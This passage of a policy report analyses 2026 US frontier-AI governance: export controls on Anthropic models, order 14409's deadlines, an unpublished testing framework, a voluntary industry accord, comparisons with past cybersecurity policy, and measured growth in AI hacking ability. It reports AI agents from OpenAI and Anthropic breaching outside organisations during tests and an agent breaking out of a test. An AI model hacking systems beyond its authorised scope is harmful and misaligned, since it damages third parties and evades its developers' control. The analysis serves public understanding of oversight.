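Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the work belonged to CAISI. However, Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Both accounts could be true if officials relied on tests that CAISI had run earlier, but neither Kessler nor Commerce has published any such tests.

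To justify the February designation, the government argued that the Pentagon cannot depend on a supplier that might restrict its use of a tool. That is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker one for making every contractor stop using the supplier's products in military work, although the appeals court accepted it.

### What the speed cost

Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but he gave no evidence for it and did not explain which feature of the models created it. The government did not publish his letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether Commerce had held other developers to the same standard, and whether it had bypassed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out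 for identifying emerging technologies.

Giving reasons can also prevent mistakes. In the February case, Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if anyone had let it respond. Even a few days of hearings might have avoided months of litigation over that point.

Speed also makes it easier to punish a critic. Lin found that this had happened in February. No court has made such a finding about June, and the evidence is mixed. Restricting only Anthropic looks suspicious, because Jassy had warned officials about every laboratory and less capable models could reproduce the results. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House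 also asked OpenAI in June to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers. OpenAI agreed, so it is unclear whether the government would have sent OpenAI a letter too.

An administration official told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level that worried them, but that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. This helps other developers only a little, because nobody outside the government knows how officials measure that level. Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary scheme in order 14409, so a developer would be unwise to treat the scheme as wholly optional.

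The order also hurt people with no part in the dispute. Customers around the world lost a product overnight, including security teams that used it to find flaws in their own systems. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California who studies technology and global conflict, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it even barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Two weeks later, Lutnick's second letter lifted this restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff, at least for Mythos 5. Another department would probably have noticed the problem if it had seen the draft.

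## What happened after the June 2026 order was signed

While the Commerce Department was restricting Anthropic's models in June and then releasing them, other agencies were working to the deadlines in order 14409. The order set dates for eight tasks, five due on 2 July and three on 1 August. It did not require agencies to report their progress publicly, so outsiders can check very little of the work.

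### The tasks due in the first 60 days

On 10 June, eight days after the signing, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian agencies how to decide which software flaws to fix first. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for civilian agencies since the order. Agencies must now consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether hackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them, rather than relying mainly on a fixed severity score.

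Suppose an agency has two security flaws to fix. One scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but it is on a machine outsiders can't reach, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The other scores 7.5, but it is on a public website that criminals already attack with an automated tool. A team working by score would fix the first flaw first, but the directive gives priority to the second. This priority makes sense if AI models are making automated attacks cheaper, which is the reason CISA gave for the change.

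CISA had probably started writing the directive before Trump signed the order, because eight days is a very short time to write one for the whole government. The directive also covers only part of CISA's task. It binds only federal agencies, so it can't help states, hospitals and utilities get AI-enabled defensive tools, which CISA was also supposed to do. Those tools were to include covered frontier models "where appropriate", but officials had until 1 August to decide which models were covered. Unless they finished early, CISA could not have known on 2 July which models it was supposed to help hospitals obtain.

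The defence tasks are harder to judge, because the order only directed the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems to "prioritize" cyber defence. OMB only had to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect flaws, so it could have met its deadline by concluding that none could. The government's personnel office had to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists, but the order set no target number.

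It is also unclear whether the Treasury set up its clearinghouse for software flaws on time. Biometric Update's July analysis describes what the clearinghouse was supposed to do but does not mention a launch. According to the analysis, the order provided no public governance structure and no independent oversight, and set no rule for cases where a company wants to delay disclosing a flaw in its own product. A shared list of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for spies, so the Treasury may have had good reason to launch the clearinghouse without announcing it.

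| Task | Due | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise defence of national security systems | 2 July | Unknown | The order asked for no public report |
| Prioritise defence of Pentagon networks | 2 July | Unknown | The order asked for no public report |
| Issue CISA directives and guidance | 2 July | In part, on 10 June | The directive, described by Biometric Update |
| Form the Treasury clearinghouse | 2 July | Unconfirmed | Biometric Update describes only its intended duties |
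| Look for grant money | 2 July | Unknown | The order asked for no public report |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | 1 August | Unknown | The order asked for no public report |
| Set a classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | Probably | Constantin reports that both are classified |
| Design the voluntary testing framework | 1 August | Yes, according to the White House | An unnamed official, cited by CBS News |

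An agency listed as "unknown" did not necessarily miss its deadline. CISA has the best public record of the agencies involved but gained little from it. In October, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the government's latest AI security project.

### The testing framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official told CBS News that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also cites a White House official, who said that the work had finished on schedule. Both reports may rely on the same person, but an official would have little reason to call an unfinished document final the day before showing it to the industry.

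Reports differ on how much the companies already knew. Constantin says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's sources say that those three and Meta had not seen details before the meeting. Both could be right if the companies had reviewed an early draft but not the final text. The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but if Semafor's sources are right, the developers had a smaller part in the final stage than that wording suggests.

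By 10 September, 40 days after the deadline, the White House had not published the framework or said when it would. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the White House asking for its release, and that the White House did not respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner found it unclear which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

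There is no official list of participants, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who has taken part. In early September, Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra, its most powerful model at the time, and called the review "productive". By October, sources had told Curi that the reviews also covered leading models from Anthropic and Google. Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let CAISI test their models, but this does not show that they joined the framework. Reuters, as cited by Biometric Update, reported that Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement. Meta was among the companies awaiting the August briefing and may have joined the framework since.

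The framework may have changed little for companies that were already cooperating. Semafor's sources expected it to mirror evaluations already under way, in which case its late publication did not delay testing. In October, CNA reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, which was running the tests, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. If that explanation is right, the framework had been in use for at least two months before the White House tried to fix how agencies ran it.

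### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep its hacking benchmark secret. If developers could see the test questions, they could train a model on them, and the model's score would no longer show what it could do on an unfamiliar network. The questions may also draw on the NSA's methods or on flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A published threshold might tempt a developer to keep a model's score just below it. Companies need secrecy too, because they are handing over unreleased products, and the government promises in the order to protect their intellectual property.

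These reasons apply much less to the framework. It describes a procedure, and the White House has not classified it, as Constantin points out. A company deciding whether to submit a model would want to know how to apply, how long the government can keep the model and who will see the results. Semafor noted that any company left out of the August briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to a framework it had not read.

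Administration officials have not explained why they are withholding it. They may want to change the terms quickly, negotiate different ones with each company, or avoid publishing something that critics on both sides would attack. Flexible, unpublished terms could help the government respond to a new model, but they would also let it treat competitors differently without anyone noticing.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to check. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold, and Biometric Update found that the order sets out no way to appeal. If the NSA told Anthropic that its model was covered but told a rival with a similar model that it was not, neither company could easily compare its result with the other's, and the public might never learn of either decision. Favouritism is a realistic worry because a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against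 Anthropic for its criticism.

Outsiders also can't tell how long a review takes. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, at about the time Altman said he had submitted it, but he may have submitted it weeks earlier. Outsiders don't know how many days the testers had, whether they considered Astra a covered model or what they found.

The government could answer many of these questions without publishing its tests. Biometric Update lists measures the order does not require, including public criteria, an unclassified summary of results and review by outside testers. Each year, the government could publish the number of models tested, the number that crossed the threshold and the average length of a review without revealing anything about the NSA's methods.

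Keeping the text secret also makes it harder to settle whether the framework is voluntary. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI was under pressure from the administration when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers in June, weeks before officials finished the framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-aligned Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had made nearly the same complaint in June, which makes partisan motives a less convincing explanation for the criticism. However, neither group can show what the text says about a company that refuses.

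### The draft order for a self-regulatory body

In August, the administration was circulating another executive order on AI. Two people who had seen a draft told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce the most advanced models (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Bessent had worked on this plan, which was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees stockbrokers.

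FINRA is a private body that most brokerage firms dealing with the public must join, and it can examine, fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves most of its rules. This arrangement works because Congress wrote it into securities law. A president can't create an equivalent for AI by executive order, because no law requires a company to join an industry body before it releases a model. An order could have invited developers to form one, or directed agencies to buy AI only from its members. Requiring every frontier developer to join would probably have taken an act of Congress.

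The draft had advantages over ordinary regulation. An industry body could pay salaries that CAISI can't match, and it could change its rules without waiting for agencies to clear them. But its members would fund it and probably supply many of its experts, so it might be too lenient with them.

The draft stalled in August, according to The Information. Officials kept working on the plan into September, but Trump reportedly decided against it after hearing from technology executives. The testing order had met similar resistance in May, but its supporters were able to save it by shortening the testing period. Supporters of the regulator had no similar concession to offer, because making compliance voluntary would have defeated much of its purpose.

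### The accord of 29 September

About a month after the draft stalled, Trump and six companies agreed on something weaker, a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

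Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, drawing on Reuters, reports that independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Both promises concern whether a system does what its designer wanted. That helps with accidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test, but much less with a model whose developer trained it to be good at hacking, or with a customer who uses that model to attack a bank. The accord therefore leaves the problem that prompted order 14409 mostly to the unpublished framework.

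The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that had agreed to testing. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, and Meta signed the accord although it had no known testing agreement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalty, and Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI that could supply one, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act indirectly, because it can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and has done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. It would have a plausible case against a company that falsely claimed to have commissioned an outside audit. Its case against a company that commissioned a lenient audit would be much weaker, because the accord sets no standard for how strict an audit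 must be.

Critics mostly object that the companies are still checking themselves. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, speaking after a hearing with Huang about the security of Nvidia's chips, said his conduct showed why technology executives could not be trusted to police themselves. Purser's argument also applies to government testers, who have to understand the same models. It supports audits by people with more access and time, whoever employs them.

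Because the accord was voluntary, officials did not need to clear a regulation or pass a bill, which is a clear advantage. According to the Associated Press, it also opened the door to future regulation. Sacks had argued that companies did not need the government at all, and told the chief executives who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They could slow down alone, but each would risk losing customers to the others. Companies that agree among themselves to delay products may also break antitrust law, so a government-backed agreement is worth more to them than Sacks's remark suggests, although this accord did not commit them to slow down.

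### Whether the hacking incidents sped things up

Between the June order and the accord, AI agents attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to Fortune. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went wrong.

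The break-ins probably did not speed up the testing framework, because Trump had set its deadline in June. They also did not prevent the draft order on self-regulation from stalling only weeks after both disclosures. They may have helped officials finish October's incident guidance, but the government had planned it long before.

No report describes Commerce sending either company a letter like the one that took Fable offline. In June, a jailbreak with no reported victims led to export controls within a day, but a real break-in by an AI company's agents in July did not. The reason may be partly legal. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so a licence requirement would not have addressed models misbehaving during the companies' own tests. Commerce had also just ended its dispute with Anthropic and may not have wanted another.

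The accord is the best evidence that the incidents influenced policy, since its promise about unintended hacking describes almost exactly what had happened. But Trump and the companies signed it 71 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and only 17 days after Amodei published a call on 12 September to pace the development of new models. Altman and Musk soon backed that call. The incidents may therefore have mattered mainly by changing what the chief executives were willing to ask for. The approaching election may also explain the timing.

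Trump did not present the accord as a response to the break-ins. Hindustan Times reports that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for the concerns. That belief would give him little reason to hurry, but he might still sign a document that had no downside for him and reassured voters. His statements are better evidence of why the accord has no penalties than of its timing.

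Seeking faster reporting, the Democratic leaders of House committees asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its agents seven days after the attack ended, so even with full compliance Congress might not have heard from the company until 22 July. A deadline that runs from detection also gives companies an incentive not to look very hard for incidents, unless the rule requires them to monitor their agents.

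### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. The morning after the vote, The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reported that they would hold at least 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided, and had gained at least 30 House seats. Trump has never before faced a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

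The most immediate new power of Democratic committee chairs from January is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Officials can ignore letters from members in the minority, and the House members who questioned Lutnick about Fable in June could not compel an answer on their own. The chairs can subpoena the tests behind his letter, or the reports that CAISI has not published.

It would be sensible for congressional committees to request the testing framework early. It is unclassified, so the White House can't withhold it on the ground that members lack security clearances. The White House could still claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain internal advice confidential, but that claim would be weaker because officials have already described the document to companies. Committees could also ask the companies for any copies they hold, since businesses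 have no executive privilege and a non-disclosure agreement does not generally excuse them from a subpoena.

Disputes between Congress and the White House can last years. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified only in June 2021, after a court fight and a settlement. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress, and it is unlikely to prosecute officials who are following the president's instructions. A committee that starts work in January 2027 has two years before the next Congress, so it will probably learn more from companies and former officials than from current officials.

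Investigations of AI policy will also compete with other inquiries for attention. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the inquiries lawmakers have promised into Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and Musk's companies, as well as AI developers. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of Lutnick's Commerce Department. Commerce also runs model tests and export controls. Its lawyers may spend much of 2027 answering questions about chips, leaving them less time for new rules on models.

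Subpoenas may still change how officials behave. An official who holds back a warning because the president might dislike it now might have to explain that choice under oath. In the worked example of the official who waits for a signal, silence became less attractive once it had a downside for the official. But the risk of a subpoena could also make officials put less in writing.

New laws will be harder to pass. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for bills on both AI systems and data centres. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four to six Republicans, depending on the two undecided races. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator votes, 67 senators, including 11 to 13 Republicans. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then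 "probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Other proposals would give AI firms a federal charter, as banks have. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency like the FDA, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. One senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Such a committee could handle AI in one place, but existing committees may resist giving it up, as departments have.

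Congress's best chance to act is probably through a bill that Trump can't easily veto. It has to pass 12 spending bills a year to fund the government, and it normally passes a defence authorisation act too. Members could add money for CAISI to one of these, or a requirement to publish the testing framework. Agencies can carry out order 14409 only with money that Congress provides, so the spending committees can also ask what agencies have done on each task before approving more.

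By early February, committee chairs will also be able to ask whether the companies met the accord's first deadlines and what the Super Intelligence Force reported.

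## How earlier cybersecurity policy was made, and how AI compares

Order 14409 is the latest in a series of executive orders on AI and cybersecurity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Four earlier rounds of cybersecurity policy have clear enough dates to compare with it. The comparison below measures how long each round took to get from its trigger to a decision by the president or Congress, and from that decision to whatever agencies had to produce.

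### The commission of 1996

On 15 July 1996 Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13010, which set up a commission to study threats to critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, banking and telephones whose failure would badly damage the country. The impetus was the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, not a cyberattack. After the bombing, Clinton had his attorney general review how vulnerable such systems were. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (White House, 1996), the text of the order, says the government has to work with private companies because they own and run many of these systems, a reason that later policies repeated.

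The commission was designed more for consultation than speed. Each participating department could nominate up to two full-time members, one of whom could come from outside government. A steering committee supervised the work, and a committee of senior officials reviewed every recommendation before it reached the president. Clinton evidently expected the process to be slow, because he also created an interim task force, chaired by the FBI, to warn infrastructure operators of threats and help them recover from attacks.

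The commission had a one-year term, which Clinton could extend. It finished its report in October 1997, three months after the original end date, according to SEJournal Online (2001). The departments then reviewed the report, which led to Presidential Decision Directive 63, according to IT Law Wiki's *President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Clinton signed the directive on 22 May 1998, 676 days after the order that created the commission. The review took about seven months, several times as long as the period between the Mythos announcement and order 14409.

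The directive set up groups inside government to protect federal systems and called for talks with industry on a plan to protect all critical infrastructure by 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Officials were to avoid new regulation where they could. The directive also encouraged companies in each sector to set up centres for sharing warnings, and the banks opened the first in 1999. Twenty-seven years later, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws has a related job. But leadership stayed unclear, and in 2001 Congress's auditors found that other agencies still disagreed about the role of the FBI's infrastructure warning centre.

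### The bill that failed in 2012

In February 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced the Cybersecurity Act, a bill that would have let Homeland Security set minimum security standards for the most important private systems. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed it, arguing that companies would spend their money on satisfying regulators instead of stopping hackers.

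In July 2012 the bill's sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered legal protection to companies that adopted them. The Chamber still objected, partly because the revised bill let existing regulators turn the voluntary practices into requirements for the industries they oversaw. Sacks raised the same fear of voluntary practices becoming mandatory about the testing order in May 2026, though the opponents in 2012 could point to a clause in the bill that allowed it.

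Supporters of the bill needed 60 votes to end debate. They got 52 on 2 August 2012 and 51 in a second vote that November. Besides business opposition, the bill faced disagreement among senators about who should be in charge. John McCain complained that it relied on Homeland Security and neglected the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, which he thought had the real expertise. In 2026, Commerce and the intelligence agencies had much the same dispute over who should be in charge of AI model testing.

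Barack Obama then did what he could without Congress, signing Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013, 194 days after the first failed vote. The order directed NIST to write a voluntary framework of good security practice for companies, with a preliminary version due in 240 days and a final one in a year. NIST published the preliminary version 12 days late, after a government shutdown, and the final version on its due date.

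That is about six times as long as order 14409 allowed for its testing framework. But NIST issued a request for comments, held five public workshops and published the result, so companies and their critics knew what companies were supposed to do under the voluntary scheme. The process at least turned the Chamber, the bill's main opponent, into a supporter of a weaker measure, which it promoted to its members.

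In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework, but it has stayed voluntary for most private companies for more than twelve years. Sacks's fear had some basis, because some regulators borrowed from the framework for their own sectors. Those regulators made it binding by using powers they already had, and no agency has that kind of power over AI developers.

### SolarWinds and order 14028

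On 13 December 2020 the security firm FireEye disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network management software made by SolarWinds. FireEye had found the code while investigating a theft from its own systems. The United States later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence. By February 2021 officials knew that the hackers had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

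Joe Biden signed order 14028 on 12 May 2021, 150 days after the disclosure and 112 days after he took office. Five days before the signing, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. The order was already in preparation by then, though many people remember it as a response to Colonial. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, had told reporters in February that an executive order was coming, and no administration could write and clear 115 provisions in five days. The attack drew attention to the signing and may have determined its date.

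Unlike the other presidential measures, which were mostly voluntary, Order 14028 was binding because it dealt with the government's own networks. It set rules for how agencies secure their systems and used federal contracts to press software suppliers to do the same.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed 55 of the order's requirements that involved leading or overseeing other agencies. Its report, *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), found that CISA, NIST and OMB had fully completed 49. Marisol Cruz Cain of the GAO told Federal News Network that her team picked those 55 as the most fundamental, and that one of the remaining six turned out not to apply. The three agencies had therefore finished 49 of 54 applicable tasks, or 91%, about three years after the signing.

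This is a good record, but most of those tasks consisted of writing guidance and supervising others. The agencies on the receiving end did worse:

- They had until November 2021 to require multifactor authentication, which adds a second check to a password. At a House hearing about a year after the order, members complained that only 13 agencies out of dozens had fully done so, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.
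- They had to keep detailed logs so that investigators could trace an intruder. In GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies had missed the required level.

Agencies can complete nearly all of order 14409's eight tasks on paper. Even if the White House is right that officials finished the testing framework on schedule, SolarWinds suggests that the slow part will be getting other people to use it. Congress could find out about such delays under order 14028 because that order set specific tasks and the GAO could ask about each one.

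### The incident-reporting law

After the Colonial attack, Congress also wanted companies to tell the government when hackers broke in. Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022, 312 days after the attack. Covered companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

Mandatory cyber incident reporting to CISA has not started because the agency has not finished the rule that says who is covered. Congress gave it two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to complete it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), so CISA could have taken three and a half years without missing a deadline. It published its proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.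 According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), it set a new target of May 2026 and later moved that to September.

CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule on cyber incident reporting to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect early in 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

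By 11 November, 1,702 days had passed since Biden signed the law. CISA spent 751 of them writing the proposal and another 910 revising it. OIRA's review had taken 41 days so far, less than the long-run average of 50. Clearance, at least in its formal stage, was therefore a tiny part of the delay.

Criticism, further consultation and a funding lapse held up the revision. The 2024 proposal would have covered an estimated 300,000 organisations, and critics called it too broad, vague about what counts as an incident, and in conflict with dozens of existing reporting rules, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). The Trump administration paused to collect more opinions. Then Homeland Security ran out of appropriated money, and CISA postponed public meetings planned for March and April 2026. CISA warned that the lapse would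 probably delay the rule, in a notice reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). More than 1,200 people took part when the meetings were held in June.

House Republicans disagreed about whether the delay was a failure. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said in June that he was glad of it, because the draft was "not good" and would have added one more reporting duty. The Republican-controlled Appropriations Committee told CISA to move faster. Garbarino has a point, since a rule that 300,000 organisations find confusing will produce a lot of useless reports. But CISA could have narrowed the rule in 2025 without another round of meetings, and during the delay it had only voluntary reports from most of the private sector.

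If CISA had met its deadline, a reporting duty might have been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its benefit would have been limited, because the duty falls on the attacked company. Hugging Face might have had to report the attack, which it disclosed publicly within days anyway, but OpenAI probably would not have.

### The five cases compared

| Trigger | Decision | Days from trigger to decision | What followed | Voluntary for companies? | Who led |
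|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission set up, July 1996 | Directive 63, May 1998 | 676 | A 2003 target for protecting infrastructure | Yes | A commission, then the White House and lead agencies |
| Senate blocks the Cybersecurity Act, August 2012 | Order 13636, February 2013 | 194 | NIST's framework, 365 days after the order | Yes | The White House; NIST wrote the framework |
| SolarWinds disclosure, December 2020 | Order 14028, May 2021 | 150 | 49 of 55 leadership tasks complete after about three years | No for agencies; suppliers through contracts | The White House, with CISA, NIST and OMB |
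| Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | Reporting law, March 2022 | 312 | Rule unfinished 1,702 days after the law | No, once the rule takes effect | Congress, then CISA |
| Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Order 14409, June 2026 | 33 to 62 | Framework finished within 60 days, according to the White House, but unpublished after 133 | Yes | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the White House |

Measured this way, the AI order was by far the fastest of the five decisions, but some of that lead comes from where the count starts. Counted from February, when the administration reportedly learned of Mythos, the order took 94 to 121 days. Biden signed order 14028 after 112 days in office, so the two orders look about equally quick if both are counted from when the president's own team could have begun work.

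Counting from 1996 also understates the time, because the commission was a response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which happened more than three years before Directive 63.

The five cases also leave out every warning that led to nothing, which nobody can date. They are therefore more useful for comparing how decisions were made than for estimating how long a decision takes on average.

### What the two fields have in common

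In both fields, private companies own what the government wants to protect or control, and presidents have started by asking for cooperation. It took nearly 24 years from Directive 63 to the first general law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. By that standard, an AI order that relies on voluntary cooperation is normal in 2026, and critics who want binding rules within a year or two are asking for them much sooner than they came in cybersecurity.

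Agencies also disagree over who should lead on AI, as they did on cybersecurity. The FBI, Homeland Security and the NSA all had claims to lead on cybersecurity, and the Treasury, Commerce and the NSA now have claims to lead on AI. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021 to end such disputes, but the office is now involved in the ones over AI.

Frontier AI policy has to cover far fewer companies than the reporting rule did. The reporting rule had to work for hospitals, water utilities and chemical plants, and much of its delay came from the difficulty of writing one definition for all of them. Six companies signed the AI accord in September, and a rule on frontier models could name a handful of developers with large legal departments, which should make it much quicker to write. But each of the six can phone the president, which a small water utility can't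 do, so AI policy loses less time to public comment and runs more risk of a late objection like the one that stopped the May signing.

Warnings about AI also come from a different source, the company that makes the product. FireEye found the SolarWinds hack after the damage had begun, and the discovery was against SolarWinds' interests. Anthropic told the government and then the public that its own unreleased product was dangerous. This gives officials a warning before the harm, which they almost never had in cybersecurity, but such a warning is easier to dismiss. Nobody doubted that the SolarWinds hack had happened, while a sceptical official in April 2026 could wonder whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

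### How fast AI hacking ability is growing

Britain's AI Security Institute measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete on its own. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every 8 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

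If a quantity doubles every T months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/T)

Order 14028 took 150 days, or 4.9 months. If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(4.9/4.7), or about 2.1, over that interval. Hackers using the best available model could therefore give it tasks about twice as long at the end of the interval as at the start. The table shows the same calculation for the other intervals, using both of the institute's doubling times.

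| Interval | Days | Growth at 8 months | Growth at 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement to order 14409 | 33 to 62 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Order 14409 to 13 October, with the framework still unpublished | 133 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| SolarWinds to order 14028 | 150 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Failed Senate vote to order 13636 | 194 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Colonial Pipeline to the reporting law | 312 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
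| 1996 commission to Directive 63 | 676 | 7 times | 26 times |

The 1996 commission could take 676 days because the systems it was studying would still be in place at the end. A government that repeated that process for AI would start by studying a model that could do 16-minute tasks and, at the faster rate of progress, end by regulating one that could do 7-hour tasks.

These numbers are rough. The institute fitted the curve to only a few models, though leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times for many tasks are experts' guesses, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Data from METR, an American non-profit that does similar measurements for software engineering, imply a similar 4.2 months. The bigger uncertainty is that the two newest models in the May analysis, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, and the institute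 could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. Both finished nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

The institute then built harder tests, but models soon solved these too. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company with commercially sensitive research. Unlike earlier simulations, it has no planted weakness for the attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. OpenAI's next models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours and that the institute said it had not expected progress this fast.

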